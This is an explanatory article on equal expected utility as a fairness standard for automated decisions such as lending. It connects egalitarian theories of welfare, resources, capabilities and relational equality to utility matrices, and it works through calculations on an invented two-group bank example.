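# Equal expected utility across groups: egalitarian fairness in automated decisions

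## What a decision system distributes and how groups are compared

Equal expected utility is a standard for judging whether an automated decision system is fair to different social groups. A system meets the standard when members of different protected groups, such as women and men, can expect the same benefit or harm from its decisions on average. The absolute difference between the two groups' averages measures how far a system falls short. The standard draws on machine learning, where researchers have proposed many statistical tests of fairness over the past decade or so, and on political philosophy, where egalitarians have argued for much longer about what people should have equal amounts of.

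*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) lists loans, insurance, job interviews, college admissions and pretrial detention among the decisions that statistical predictions now inform or make. Some of these systems have harmed particular groups. Austria's public employment service used an algorithm to score job seekers on their prospects. It systematically gave women, older people and disabled people lower scores, which reduced their access to support programmes. In US healthcare, a widely used algorithm for finding patients with high needs used past costs as a proxy for need, so fewer Black patients got the support they needed.

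### From a score to a decision

A bank deciding on a loan application cannot know in advance whether the applicant will repay. Researchers write Y for the unknown outcome (Y = 1 if the applicant would repay, Y = 0 if not) and D for the decision (D = 1 for approval, D = 0 for refusal). The bank is the decision maker, and the applicant is the decision subject.

The bank has facts about each applicant, such as income and past borrowing. Its modellers fit a statistical model to earlier loans, and the model turns these facts into a score, an estimate of the probability that Y = 1. A decision rule, usually a threshold, then turns the score into a yes or a no. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank that lends to everyone with an estimated repayment probability above 80 per cent.

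The model does not supply the threshold. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, derive it for a bank that wants as much profit as possible. Let p be the probability of repayment, α the bank's profit if the applicant repays, β its loss if the applicant defaults, and γ what it could earn by putting the money elsewhere. Lending earns pα − (1 − p)β on average. The bank should lend when that is more than γ, which is the case when

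p > (β + γ) / (α + β).

Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank 100, a default costs it 400, and the alternative earns nothing. The threshold is 400/500, or 0.80. If the bank charges more interest, so that a repaid loan earns 200, while repayment probabilities stay the same, the threshold drops to 400/600, or about 0.67. The bank would refuse an applicant with a score of 0.75 under the first threshold but lend to them under the second, even though the prediction is the same. If one group has many applicants with scores between 0.67 and 0.80 while another has few, the new interest rate also changes how the two groups fare relative to each other.

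For this reason, Scantamburlo and colleagues hold that fairness is a property of the whole system, prediction and rule together. A prediction affects people only if someone acts on it. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* supports this view. COMPAS is a tool that many US states and localities use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Suppose it wrongly flags more Black prisoners than white ones as high risk. That seems unfair to the Black prisoners if the authorities keep flagged people in prison, but not if they offer flagged people helpful services instead, even though the errors are the same.

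Some philosophers would not fully agree with this, because they think that believing certain things about a person can itself wrong them. Scantamburlo and colleagues leave that debate aside. Any test based on benefits and harms has to do the same, since a belief affects its result only once somebody acts on it.

### Benefit and harm over many decisions

A loan decision helps or hurts one applicant, but a bank applies the same rule thousands of times. Together, these decisions determine how many people in each group get a loan they can repay, how many get one they cannot, and how many are turned away. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, treat these totals as a distribution of benefit and harm among social groups. Even if the bank did not intend to distribute anything, one can ask whether the rule's distribution is just,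 as philosophers do about taxes or schools.

Comparing the groups' shares requires a common measure, which here is expected utility. A result's utility is a number that represents how good or bad the result is for the decision subject. A group's expected utility is the average of these numbers over its members.

Suppose ten people apply for loans, and a repaid loan is worth 2 units to the applicant, a default −1, and a refusal 0. Six applicants repay their loans, one defaults, and the lender refuses three. The total utility is 6 × 2 + 1 × (−1) + 3 × 0 = 11, so the expected utility is 11/10 = 1.1 units per applicant. No applicant receives 1.1 units, but someone who knew only that they were one of the ten could expect that much on average.

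The bank also has an expected utility, measured in money, which is easy to confuse with the applicants'. Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) model the two separately in *First-See-Then-Design*. They object to the common habit of testing fairness on predictions alone, because groups with equal rates of correct prediction may still benefit unequally. They point out that a creditworthy applicant from a poor community may lose more from a refusal than a well-connected one, who has more alternatives.

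Researchers usually apply the measure only to what people gain or lose through the decisions themselves, as Hertweck and colleagues do, and ignore how well off people were before. So a rich group and a poor group that each gain 1.1 units per applicant count as equal, and the gap between them doesn't change.

### Which groups, and why equality

The third letter in the standard notation, A, stands for the protected attribute, a characteristic such as gender, ethnicity or age. People who share a value of A form a protected group. Theorists of discrimination focus on groups that matter socially, and Hertweck and colleagues add that group membership should be a plausible direct or indirect cause of inequality in the prediction or the outcome. Race meets this condition in a racist society, as does a combination of race and gender if the society is also sexist. Being born on an even-numbered day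 does not meet it, even if the data showed a gap between even-day and odd-day applicants.

Group fairness is a family of tests that compare averages across groups. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) say it targets systematic disadvantage that comes from group membership. Other approaches compare similar individuals, or compare what happened to a person with what would have happened if they had belonged to another group.

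Within the family, the choice of what to average matters a great deal, as the dispute over COMPAS showed. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Yet Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, which was the fairness test the tool's defenders preferred. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, computer scientists then proved that an imperfect tool can satisfy both tests only in highly unusual circumstances if the groups differ in their base rates, meaning the share of each group's members with Y = 1. Base rates often differ, for loan repayment as for reoffending, so anyone testing a system has to choose between the tests on grounds other than mathematics.

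Comparing groups does not settle whether a decision system is just or whether it works. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, asks whether using COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity, given that the tool helps officials detain people for crimes they have not committed. Narayanan also notes that vendors of hiring software advertise their bias audits without showing that the software can predict who will do the job well.

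The case for equality comes from egalitarianism, the school of political philosophy that treats equality as the chief value of a just political system. Nearly all political theorists accept that human beings have equal moral worth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025), egalitarians go further and want social institutions that bring about much more equality than there is now. Distributive egalitarians want people to have equal shares of some good, though they disagree about whether that good is welfare, resources, capabilities or something else. Relational egalitarians want a society whose members stand as equals, without hierarchy or exploitation. A test that compares average utilities is distributive. Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, first set out the connection between egalitarianism and machine learning at length, and suggested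 that "fairness" in machine learning is best understood as a placeholder for various egalitarian ideas. He also observed that most of the technical work assumes everyone values a given outcome equally.

### Four choices behind a fairness test

The criterion of equal expected utility, in the form that researchers now use, comes from Joachim Baumann, Corinna Hertweck, Michele Loi and Christoph Heitz, who proposed it in 2022 and revised the proposal in 2023. In their view, anyone who tests a system for group fairness makes four choices, knowingly or not:

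- Utility: how to measure the good or harm that a decision does to the person it concerns.
- Groups: which social groups to compare.
- Claims: which features, such as need or merit, give people different moral claims to the benefit, so that the comparison should run only between people who are alike in them.
- Pattern: how utility should be spread, whether equally, or so that the worst-off group has as much as possible, or so that every group reaches some minimum.

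The egalitarian criterion results when the answer to the last question is "equally". Baumann and colleagues' contribution is to combine the four elements, which they do not present as new, and to prove that the standard statistical tests are special cases of the combination.

Two examples illustrate the idea of the proof. If every approval counts as 1 and every refusal as 0, for everyone, then a group's expected utility is its approval rate, and the egalitarian criterion becomes statistical parity, which requires equal approval rates across groups. If we keep these values but compare only people who would repay (Y = 1), the average becomes the true-positive rate, the share of these people whom the bank approves. The criterion then becomes true-positive parity, which machine-learning researchers call "equality of opportunity".

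An auditor can use this result to identify the moral assumptions behind a statistical test. A bank that aims at equal true-positive rates for men and women acts as if a loan were worth the same to every applicant who would repay, as if only those applicants had a claim to benefit, and as if the fate of borrowers who default did not matter. Baumann and colleagues think there are good reasons to dispute each of these assumptions. The people who chose the test may not believe them, and may have picked approval rates or true-positive rates because these are easy to count. But if they are asked to defend the choice, they will have to defend these assumptions or find a different argument for the same test.

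The scheme does not accommodate some ideas of justice. Baumann and colleagues mention Robert Nozick's entitlement theory and say it is unclear how anyone could turn such a theory into a formal criterion. The scheme remains useful for theories about how benefits are spread, and Wilms and Heitz still build on it in 2026.

### A bank with two groups of applicants

A hypothetical bank receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, group A and group B. (A alone still stands for the attribute that separates the groups.) The bank decides as follows.

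| Invented figures | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay (Y = 1) | 800 | 600 |
| of these, approved | 720 | 480 |
| of these, refused | 80 | 120 |
| Would default (Y = 0) | 200 | 400 |
| of these, approved | 80 | 120 |
| of these, refused | 120 | 280 |
| All approved (D = 1) | 800 | 600 |
| Approval rate | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| True-positive rate | 0.90 | 0.80 |

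A real bank could not fill in the whole table, because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. An auditor has to estimate the rows for those people.

The bank approves 800/1,000 = 0.80 of group A and 600/1,000 = 0.60 of group B. Among people who would repay, it approves 720/800 = 0.90 in group A and 480/600 = 0.80 in group B. Group B's approval rate is therefore 0.20 lower overall and 0.10 lower among people who would repay.

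The bank can reply to the first figure that the difference in approvals follows the difference in base rates, since it approves exactly as many people in each group as would repay, 800 in group A and 600 in group B. But not everyone it approves would repay. In group B, it refuses 120 applicants who would have repaid and lends to 120 who will default. A creditworthy applicant in group B therefore has a one in five chance of being refused, compared with one in ten in group A, and the difference in base rates does not justify that gap.

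Applicants who would default are harder to compare. The bank approves 80 of the 200 in group A, a rate of 0.40, and 120 of the 400 in group B, a rate of 0.30. If having the money benefits even someone who cannot repay it, group B's would-be defaulters get less of that benefit. If default leaves people worse off than refusal, the lower approval rate spares a larger share of them, although group B still has more defaults per 1,000 applicants, 120 against 80. Whether the groups are unequal here, and in whose favour, depends on what a loan is supposed to give the person who receives it.

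## What should be equal: welfare, resources, capabilities or standing

Distributive egalitarians want people to have equal shares of some good, which philosophers call the currency of egalitarian justice. The choice of currency matters because two people with the same income can be very unequal in how satisfied they are or in what they are able to do. Making them equally satisfied would usually mean giving them different incomes. An auditor of the hypothetical bank has to choose a currency of justice before deciding whether a loan to someone who will default counts as a benefit, a harm or neither.

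Much of the modern debate goes back to *Equality of What?* (1979), a lecture at Stanford University in which the economist Amartya Sen rejected two popular accounts of what should be equal and proposed a new one.

### Utility, primary goods and capabilities

In Sen's lecture, utility means pleasure or the fulfilment of desires. Utilitarians want to maximize the sum of everyone's utility. When distributing income, they give each unit to whoever would gain most from it, until everyone would gain the same from one more. This leads to equal shares if everyone turns income into utility in the same way, but people don't. Sen imagines a disabled man who gets half as much utility from any given income as another person, a "pleasure-wizard".

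Suppose the two of them have 100 units of income to share, and the pleasure-wizard's utility is the square root of income. If the disabled man receives x, their total utility is

½√x + √(100 − x),

which is largest when x = 20. The table compares this division with two others.

| Invented figures | Disabled man's income | Pleasure-wizard's income | Disabled man's utility | Pleasure-wizard's utility |
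|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total utility | 20 | 80 | 2.2 | 8.9 |
| Equal income | 50 | 50 | 3.5 | 7.1 |
| Equal utility | 80 | 20 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The utilitarian gives the disabled man the smaller share because he gets less out of income. He is then worse off both because he has less income and because he benefits less from what he has. Sen's argument requires only that some disabilities reduce what a person gets out of income, and he does not claim that all of them do.

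Someone who wants equal utility would give the man 80 units, but Sen thinks equalizing utility is the wrong reason to help him. Suppose he is as content as everyone else because he is cheerful or expects little from life. On the equal utility view, he then has no claim to extra income, although he still cannot get around. If he should get help with that, it must be for some reason other than unhappiness.

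Sen also takes up the philosopher John Rawls's point that some people enjoy discriminating against others. Anyone who judges a situation by utility alone has to count this enjoyment as fully as any other equally intense pleasure. In the lending example, the pleasure that some members of group A might take in seeing group B refused loans would count in favour of refusing them.

Rawls avoided these problems by measuring advantage in "primary social goods", things that every rational person is presumed to want, such as rights, opportunities, income and the social bases of self-respect. People's moods don't affect this measure, but disability doesn't either, so the disabled man in the middle row of the table gets the same income as anyone else. Rawls defended setting such hard cases aside because the pity and anxiety they can arouse distract our moral perception. Sen replied that hard cases exist,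 and that leaving them out for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake. Ordinary people's needs also vary with their health, climate, working conditions and even body size. Sen saw an element of "fetishism" in Rawls's approach because it treats goods themselves as advantage, when what matters is what they do for people.

Sen proposed equalising basic capabilities, meaning what a person is able to do, such as move about, eat adequately or take part in the life of the community. A wheelchair user and a person who walks may have the same income, but they are unequal in capability if only one of them can get across town.

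Sen himself raised the most serious difficulty for this proposal. Comparing two people's capabilities requires weighing, for example, mobility against nourishment, and Sen expected the weights to depend partly on each society's conventions. Rawls has a similar problem because he has to weigh different primary goods against each other, although one of them, income, at least comes in units that anyone can count.

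### Expensive tastes and equality of resources

The legal philosopher Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality?*, also rejected equal welfare and concluded that people should have equal resources instead. In his best-known argument, a wealthy man is drawing up his will. One of his children is blind, one is a playboy with expensive tastes, one is a poet with modest needs, and one is a sculptor who works in costly materials. To give them equal welfare, he must leave more to the blind child, which seems right. But he must also leave more to the playboy, who needs more money to be as satisfied as the poet. Most people would resist that conclusion, just as they would resist giving a larger share to someone who likes champagne than to someone who likes beer. Dworkin places the sculptor somewhere between the blind child and the playboy.

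A welfare egalitarian might make an exception for expensive tastes, but Dworkin has a further argument about comparing how well people's lives are going. Jack and Jill are equally healthy, have the same resources and enjoy their days equally. Jack thinks that any busy, ordinary life is valuable, while Jill has much higher standards and considers her own life a near failure. This is no reason to transfer money from Jack to Jill, since they differ only in their beliefs about what makes a life good. Dworkin suggests that it would be better to compare how much each of them can reasonably regret not having or not having done. But nobody can reasonably regret having no more than a fair share of resources. We therefore need to know what a fair share is before we can make this comparison, so we cannot use it to work out what a fair share is.

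Dworkin set out his theory of fair shares in the second part of the essay, and *What Is the Point of Equality?* (Anderson, 1999) summarises it. Dworkin imagines an auction in which everyone has the same amount of money to bid for the available resources. Afterwards, nobody prefers anyone else's bundle to their own, a condition economists call envy-freeness. The champagne drinker can have champagne, but at a price that reflects how much other people wanted it. For disabilities, Dworkin asks what insurance people would have bought if everyone had been equally likely to become disabled, and has the state pay compensation accordingly. A disabled person can therefore receive more than others, which partly answers Sen's objection to Rawls. Anderson objects that if a severe disability is rare enough, it might have been rational not to insure against it, and the people who have it would get nothing.

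Anderson also notes that preferences matter in both theories. For a welfare egalitarian, a person's claim depends on their own tastes, while for a resource egalitarian it depends on everyone's tastes, because these determine what the resources would cost at the auction.

### Opportunity for welfare and access to advantage

In 1989 the philosopher Richard Arneson defended equal opportunity for welfare, a revised form of equality of welfare. In Anderson's summary, people reaching adulthood should face sets of options with the same total expected utility. After that, what happens to them depends on their choices and the risks they take. This answers Dworkin's example of Louis, who trains himself to need ancient claret and plovers' eggs. Louis had the opportunity to be satisfied with less, so on this view nobody owes him compensation for his expensive tastes.

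Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, agreed with Arneson about Louis and used the same idea to answer the argument about regret, saying that a fair share could be one that gives everyone an equal opportunity for welfare. But Cohen did not think welfare was the only thing that should be equal. Tiny Tim, the disabled boy in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, is happy and needs little to stay happy, so he has plenty of opportunity for welfare, but egalitarians would still want him to have a wheelchair.

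Cohen argues against equality of resources with the example of a man who can move his arms better than most people but suffers severe pain afterwards. An expensive medicine prevents the pain. Cohen is sure that egalitarians would give the man this medicine, even though he is not short of any ability. Cohen thinks that saying the man lacks the resource of being able to avoid pain would express a concern for welfare in the language of resources. The example is also awkward for anyone who measures capabilities only by what people can do.

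In another of Cohen's examples, Paul loves photography and Fred loves fishing. Fred can easily afford to fish, but photography is too expensive for Paul, who hates fishing and cannot help hating it. They have equal resources, and Paul could go fishing as often as Fred does, so Dworkin has no reason to help him. Cohen would subsidise Paul's photography.

Cohen therefore proposed equal access to advantage, where advantage includes both resources and welfare. Its obvious weakness is the lack of a common unit. Cohen himself regretted its "unlovely heterogeneity", and he could not say systematically what counts as an advantage or how to compare two people's overall positions. Resource egalitarians also have an answer to the photography example. As Anderson reports it, a claim on other people should take account of the burden on them as well as the benefit to the claimant, and photography is expensive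 because other people want the same resources. This is a good reason not to pay for Paul's camera, but a much weaker reason to withhold the medicine, because severe pain is not a taste.

### Equality as a relation between people

Anderson thinks egalitarians lost sight of the point of equality when they searched for a currency. She groups Dworkin, Arneson and Cohen as "luck egalitarians", who want to compensate people for undeserved bad luck. In her view, egalitarians should aim to end oppression and create a community whose members relate to one another as equals. She points to the demands of actual political movements. Gay and lesbian people have sought to live openly without being shamed or attacked for it. Disabled people have campaigned against public spaces that shut them out and against stereotypes of them as incompetent. A larger share of income or welfare would not meet these demands.

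Anderson's best-known example is a set of letters that an imaginary State Equality Board sends with people's compensation payments. The board tells disabled people that their lives are less worth living than other people's. It tells people with few marketable talents that nobody values what they can do, and it commiserates with ugly and awkward people because nobody wants to be their friend. She holds that luck egalitarians base people's claims on their inferiority to others, and that these grounds express pity whether or not the state announces them.

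Arneson (1999), in a commentary on Anderson's essay, describes luck egalitarianism as the aim of removing, as far as possible, the effects of bad luck that people suffer through no fault or choice of their own. A luck egalitarian can reply to Anderson that this aim does not require the reasons given in the letters. Cohen observes that egalitarians would provide a wheelchair before asking how miserable its user is. A letter saying that someone needs a wheelchair to get around and will receive one would not insult anybody. The reply is weaker for people who lack talent or charm, because the state would have to judge their personal qualities before compensating them.

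A luck egalitarian can also object that respect is not enough. People might treat one another as equals while some had far worse prospects purely through bad luck, which seems unfair. But Anderson does care about distribution. She wants a democratic state to guarantee everyone access to the social conditions of their freedom at all times. She thinks goods matter because people need them to live as equals, so it is less important whether everyone has the same amount.

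### What an auditor would record

An auditor of the bank's decisions would record different things under each of these views. The welfare figures below value a repaid loan at 2, a default at −1 and a refusal at 0, as in the earlier example of ten applicants. The two rows for capabilities change only the value of a repaid loan in group B.

| Invented figures | Value of a loan | Group A | Group B | Gap |
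|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | 1 for every loan | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Welfare | 2 if repaid, −1 if not | 1.36 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Capabilities, if a loan buys less in group B | 1.5 if repaid in group B | 1.36 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Capabilities, if a loan opens up more in group B | 3 if repaid in group B | 1.36 | 1.32 | 0.04 |

To measure resources, the auditor counts loans. A careful auditor would also record their size and interest rate, but not whether the borrower could repay. To measure welfare, the auditor weighs how each loan affects the borrower. In group B, 480 repaid loans at 2 units each and 120 defaults at −1 unit each give 840 units, or 0.84 per applicant. The resource gap of 0.20 and the welfare gap of 0.52 are in different units, so it isn't useful to call the welfare gap larger.

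The two currencies can still lead to opposite advice. Suppose that, to equalise the number of loans, the bank approves 200 more applicants from group B, chosen at random from the 400 it had refused. Of those 400, 120 would repay and 280 would default, so the bank can expect 60 of the new loans to be repaid and 140 to default. Both groups now have 800 loans, and the resource gap is zero. But group B's total welfare changes by 60 × 2 − 140 = −20 units, which lowers its average from 0.84 to 0.82.

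An auditor who compares capabilities asks what people can do with a loan. Suppose most applicants want to buy a car to get to work. If many people in group B need a specially adapted car, the same sum buys them less mobility. If a repaid loan is then worth 1.5 to them instead of 2, the gap grows to 0.76. Suppose instead that group B lives in a district without buses and needs cars to reach jobs that group A can reach without them. If a repaid loan is worth 3 to group B, the gap almost disappears, even though the bank's decisions are the same.

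This second result would not satisfy Sen, who wanted people to be equal in what they are able to do altogether. The figures include only what the decisions add, and a loan adds more in group B because its members start with fewer options. A difference of 0.04 in what the loans add is compatible with a large difference in how many people can get to work. Sen also mentioned using a measure of capabilities to judge the strength of people's claims by how much help would add. By that standard, the value of 3 is a reason to lend more to group B. An auditor who only checks whether the gains are equal would instead take it as a sign that group B is already doing well.

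The table has no row for standing because the utility matrix contains no information about it. Suppose two banks make the same decisions about the same 2,000 people and get the same repayments. One treats all applicants alike, while the other requires everyone in group B to bring a member of group A to vouch for them. To find this difference, the auditor would have to read the application rules and the letters, and talk to applicants.

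### The debate in machine learning

Computer scientists had been using ideas about distribution for some time before anyone compared the things that could be made equal. In *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning*, Gajane and Pechenizkiy (2017) surveyed the field's definitions of fairness and matched each to a theory of justice. They suggested two ideas that they said machine learning researchers had not yet considered, Dworkin's equality of resources and Sen's equality of capabilities. Both would make up for disadvantages that people did not choose. They thought the capability approach went further because it also covers disadvantages that society attaches to characteristics such as gender. They asked other researchers to formalise the two ideas, but warned that both require a lot of information about people and that it is hard to say which capabilities are valuable.

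One definition in Gajane and Pechenizkiy's survey already resembled part of Dworkin's theory, and they relate it to envy-freeness. It applies to systems with a separate decision rule for each group, and requires that no group would receive more favourable decisions under another group's rule. But a system with a single rule for everybody passes automatically. The hypothetical bank therefore passes if it uses the same threshold for both groups, even though it approves 80 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other. Dworkin's test is much more demanding because it compares what people actually have rather than the rules that apply to them.

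Binns suggested that the right currency may depend on the context. Decisions about loans and insurance mainly distribute resources, while blocking someone from an online discussion may affect their welfare or capabilities more directly. He found that most of the technical work assumes everyone values a decision alike. That assumption may be safe for loans and jobs, which nearly everyone would rather get than be refused, but it is doubtful for recommender systems, where people disagree about which results are better. Even for loans, it is safe only about which outcome people prefer. They can still differ about how much better a loan is than a refusal, which affects expected utility.

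Binns also described harms that do not consist in anyone getting less of something, such as the gender biases researchers had found in word embeddings, which are numerical representations of words that programs learn from large collections of text. These harms concern how a group appears in the data and the systems built on it, and there may be no decision about a particular person to quantify. Concern for standing sometimes supports a simple count, though. In Binns's example of airport security, social solidarity may require that officials not search one group more often than others, even if the groups really differ in their base rates. A relational egalitarian could then ask for equal search rates without claiming that a search is equally unpleasant for everyone.

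Many researchers described unfairness as a problem of "resource allocation". In *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, Lundgard (2020) objected that this assumes resources are what should be distributed fairly before anyone has discussed the alternatives. He separated the measure, which is what people should have, from the rule for distributing it. In the demand for equal predictive accuracy, for example, accuracy is the measure and equality is the rule. Lundgard argued that measures of this kind resemble Rawls's resources and share the defect Sen had found in them, which is that they don't account for differences between people, particularly the disadvantage of disabled people. He recommended choosing capabilities as the measure, through a participatory and democratic process.

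Accuracy only loosely resembles a resource, since nobody owns or spends it. The criticism applies more clearly to a bank that only counts approvals. Even there, measuring resources does better on one of Lundgard's own criteria, whether the public can understand and verify a measure. Anyone with the bank's records can check that it approved 600 applicants in group B, but checking whether a loan is worth 1.5 or 3 to them requires a study, and people may dispute its results.

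### Whether utility can stand for any currency

The framework of Baumann and colleagues seems to avoid the debate, because its users can decide what "utility" means. Hertweck and colleagues define utility as what people have "(objective) reasons to desire". They leave the choice of measure to experts and stakeholders, who might choose money in one setting and health outcomes in another.

This notion of utility is much wider than the one Sen attacked. Sen held that anyone who considers objective facts, such as whether a person is hungry or cold, has already given up the view that only utility matters. A contented disabled man has good reason to want to get around, so his mobility can count as utility in the wide sense even if he never complains. Capabilities therefore fit into the framework fairly well, as long as the utility values can differ between groups. Hertweck and colleagues say that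 the same loan can produce different levels of utility or capability for different people, but their example compares people who can repay with people who cannot. Users of the framework have to add differences like the adapted car themselves, and they would also need to look at what people could do before the decision.

Resources fit less well, though the arithmetic is easy. If an auditor gives every loan the value 1, expected utility is the approval rate. But Rawls and Dworkin counted resources because they thought people's claims should not depend on how much satisfaction they get from their share. If the applicants and other stakeholders choose the values, their choices may violate that principle. Suppose people in group B have grander ambitions, so a repaid loan satisfies them half as much and they value it at 1 instead of 2. Their average drops to (480 − 120)/1,000 = 0.36, and the gap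 from group A widens from 0.52 to 1.00. The auditor would now urge the bank to do more for group B because its members have expensive ambitions. The word "objective" prevents this only if the people setting the values already agree that such ambitions should not count, which is what welfare and resource egalitarians disagree about.

The utility matrix also leaves out Dworkin's idea of cost. At his auction, the value of a resource depends on what others would have paid for it, but the matrix describes only how a decision affects the applicant, not how it affects the person who might otherwise have had the money. Rawls would also object when the decision is about liberty, because he allowed no trade-off between basic liberties and economic gains. But if pretrial detention has a value of −10, ten people who each gain one unit offset it.

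Of these views, relational egalitarianism is the one whose concerns expected utility captures least. One could try to count demeaning treatment as a loss of utility. Suppose the requirement to bring someone from group A lowers the utility of each applicant in group B by 0.2 units. Group B's average falls from 0.84 to 0.64, and the gap between the groups rises from 0.52 to 0.72. The bank could bring the gap back to 0.52 by approving another 100 applicants from group B who will repay, since 100 × 2/1,000 = 0.2. By this measure, the extra loans make up for the humiliation. Anderson argues that a remedy should match the kind of injustice it addresses, and that private satisfactions cannot justify a disadvantage that others impose in public. In her view, the bank should drop the requirement, however many loans it offers in exchange.

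Sen had noticed a similar limit in 1979 when discussing equal pay. A woman who earns less than the men in the same job can demand the same pay because she does the same work, without having to show that her well-being is lower than theirs. Likewise, a creditworthy applicant whom the bank refuses because she belongs to group B has a complaint even if the refusal turns out to be good for her, say because she would have spent the money on a business that was about to fail. Measured by expected utility, the refusal would count as a benefit. An auditor who accepts these objections can still calculate expected utilities, but should also report the number of loans and treat discrimination and demeaning rules as separate faults that the bank cannot offset by lending more.

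## Putting numbers on benefit and harm

After deciding what counts as a benefit, an auditor comparing the bank's two groups still needs numbers for how much better a repaid loan is than a refusal, and how much worse a default is. The earlier calculations used 2, −1 and 0 as placeholders. Researchers put such values in a utility matrix, which has one weight for each combination of the decision D and the outcome Y.

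### The four weights

Baumann and colleagues write the utility of a single decision subject as

u = w₁₁·d·y + w₁₀·d·(1 − y) + w₀₁·(1 − d)·y + w₀₀·(1 − d)·(1 − y).

Here d and y are that person's values of D and Y. The two digits after each w are the decision and the outcome, in that order, so w₁₀ is the value of an approval that ends in default. Because d and y can only be 0 or 1, three of the four terms are always zero, and the remaining one is the weight for what happened to this person. As before, a group's expected utility is the average over its members.

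Hertweck and colleagues show how one might fill in the matrix for a bank. They describe what happens to the applicant in each case before choosing a number.

| Decision and outcome | What happens to the applicant | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, repays | Gets the loan and can use it as planned | +10 |
| Approved, defaults | Gets the loan but ends up in debt and will find it harder to borrow again | −5 |
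| Refused, would have repaid | Has to spend time applying to another bank | −1 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | Misses no real opportunity | 0 |

Ten units of benefit have meaning only in proportion to the other weights. Here, a default does half as much harm as a repaid loan does good, and refusing a creditworthy applicant does a tenth as much. The people who choose the weights therefore need a reference point and a unit. The reference point in this matrix is the refusal of someone who would have defaulted, which counts as 0. If a repaid loan is the unit and counts as 1, a default counts as −0.5 and the refusal of a creditworthy applicant as −0.1. Multiplying all four weights by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, never changes whether two groups have equal expected utility. Multiplication does change the size of the gap, so an auditor who reports a gap should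 also report the unit. The unit can also come from outside the matrix, such as money or, in a medical example by Baumann and colleagues, years of healthy life.

Hertweck and colleagues suggest that the bank consult representatives of the applicants, or experts from philosophy and the social sciences. Someone who has been turned down knows how long it took to find another lender, while a debt adviser has seen what happens to people in the years after a default.

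With these weights, the expected utility of group A is

(720 × 10 + 80 × (−5) + 80 × (−1) + 120 × 0) / 1,000 = 6.72,

and that of group B is

(480 × 10 + 120 × (−5) + 120 × (−1) + 280 × 0) / 1,000 = 4.08.

The gap is 2.64 units per applicant. Repaid loans account for 2.40 of it, defaults for 0.20 and refusals of creditworthy applicants for 0.04. The weights of 10 and −5 are five times the earlier placeholder values of 2 and −1, so the only change apart from scale is the small penalty for refusing creditworthy applicants.

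### Trying other values

Reasonable people could choose different weights, so the auditor should find out which conclusions depend on the choice. The table below changes one weight at a time. Its last column uses the earlier example of 200 extra approvals in group B, of which the bank can expect 60 to end in repayment and 140 in default.

| Invented figures | Group A | Group B | Gap | Change in B's average from 200 more approvals |
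|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of Hertweck and colleagues | 6.72 | 4.08 | 2.64 | −0.04 |
| A default counts −20 | 5.52 | 2.28 | 3.24 | −2.14 |
| A default counts +2, since the borrower had the use of the money | 7.28 | 4.92 | 2.36 | +0.94 |
| Refusing a creditworthy applicant counts −5 | 6.40 | 3.60 | 2.80 | +0.20 |

Group A does better in every row. If the other weights stay the same, the gap disappears only when a default is weighted at 61 units, six times as much as a repaid loan. The auditor can therefore be confident that Group A does better.

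Whether more lending would help group B is much less certain. A loan raises an applicant's expected utility if the probability of repayment is greater than

(w₀₀ − w₁₀) / (w₁₁ − w₁₀ − w₀₁ + w₀₀),

which is 5/16, or about 0.31, for the original weights. The applicants whom the bank refused in group B have an average repayment probability of 0.30, so they are slightly better off without a loan. If refusing a creditworthy applicant counts −5, the threshold falls to 0.25, and the same people are better off with one. Hertweck and colleagues chose −1 on the assumption that other banks would approve the application. That may be wrong if the other banks use similar models, so the weight that contributes least to the gap can still determine what the bank ought to do about it.

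The threshold also helps check the weights. The original matrix implies that a person with a one in three chance of repaying should want the loan. Stakeholders who find that reckless have probably set the harm of default too low.

### Similar rates with different consequences

An auditor might hope to avoid all this by checking that the groups have nearly the same probabilities of approval, repayment and so on. Fadina and Schmidt (2024), in *When fairness metrics fail*, argue that this is not enough. They start from a formula for a group's expected utility. With the decision before the outcome in each index, as above, it is

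E[U] = P(D = 1, Y = 1)·(w₁₁ − w₁₀) + P(D = 0, Y = 0)·(w₀₀ − w₀₁) + P(D = 1)·(w₁₀ − w₀₁) + w₀₁.

Read from right to left, the formula starts with the value of a refused creditworthy applicant, w₀₁, for everyone. It then adjusts for the people the bank approves, for those it refuses who would have defaulted, and for those who get a loan and repay it. For group A, this gives 0.72 × 15 + 0.12 × 1 + 0.80 × (−4) − 1 = 6.72, as before. The approval rate is only one of the formula's three probabilities, so equal approval rates do not guarantee equal expected utility.

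If all three probabilities are the same for both groups, their expected utilities are equal whatever the weights. In practice the probabilities will differ a little, and many researchers accept differences below some small tolerance, ε. Fadina and Schmidt prove that if each of the three probabilities differs by at most ε between the groups, and each of the three differences between weights is at most K, then the disadvantage is at most 3εK. In the lending example, K is 15. If the bank kept the difference between the groups to at most 0.01 for each probability, the disadvantage would be at most 3 × 0.01 × 15 = 0.45 units.

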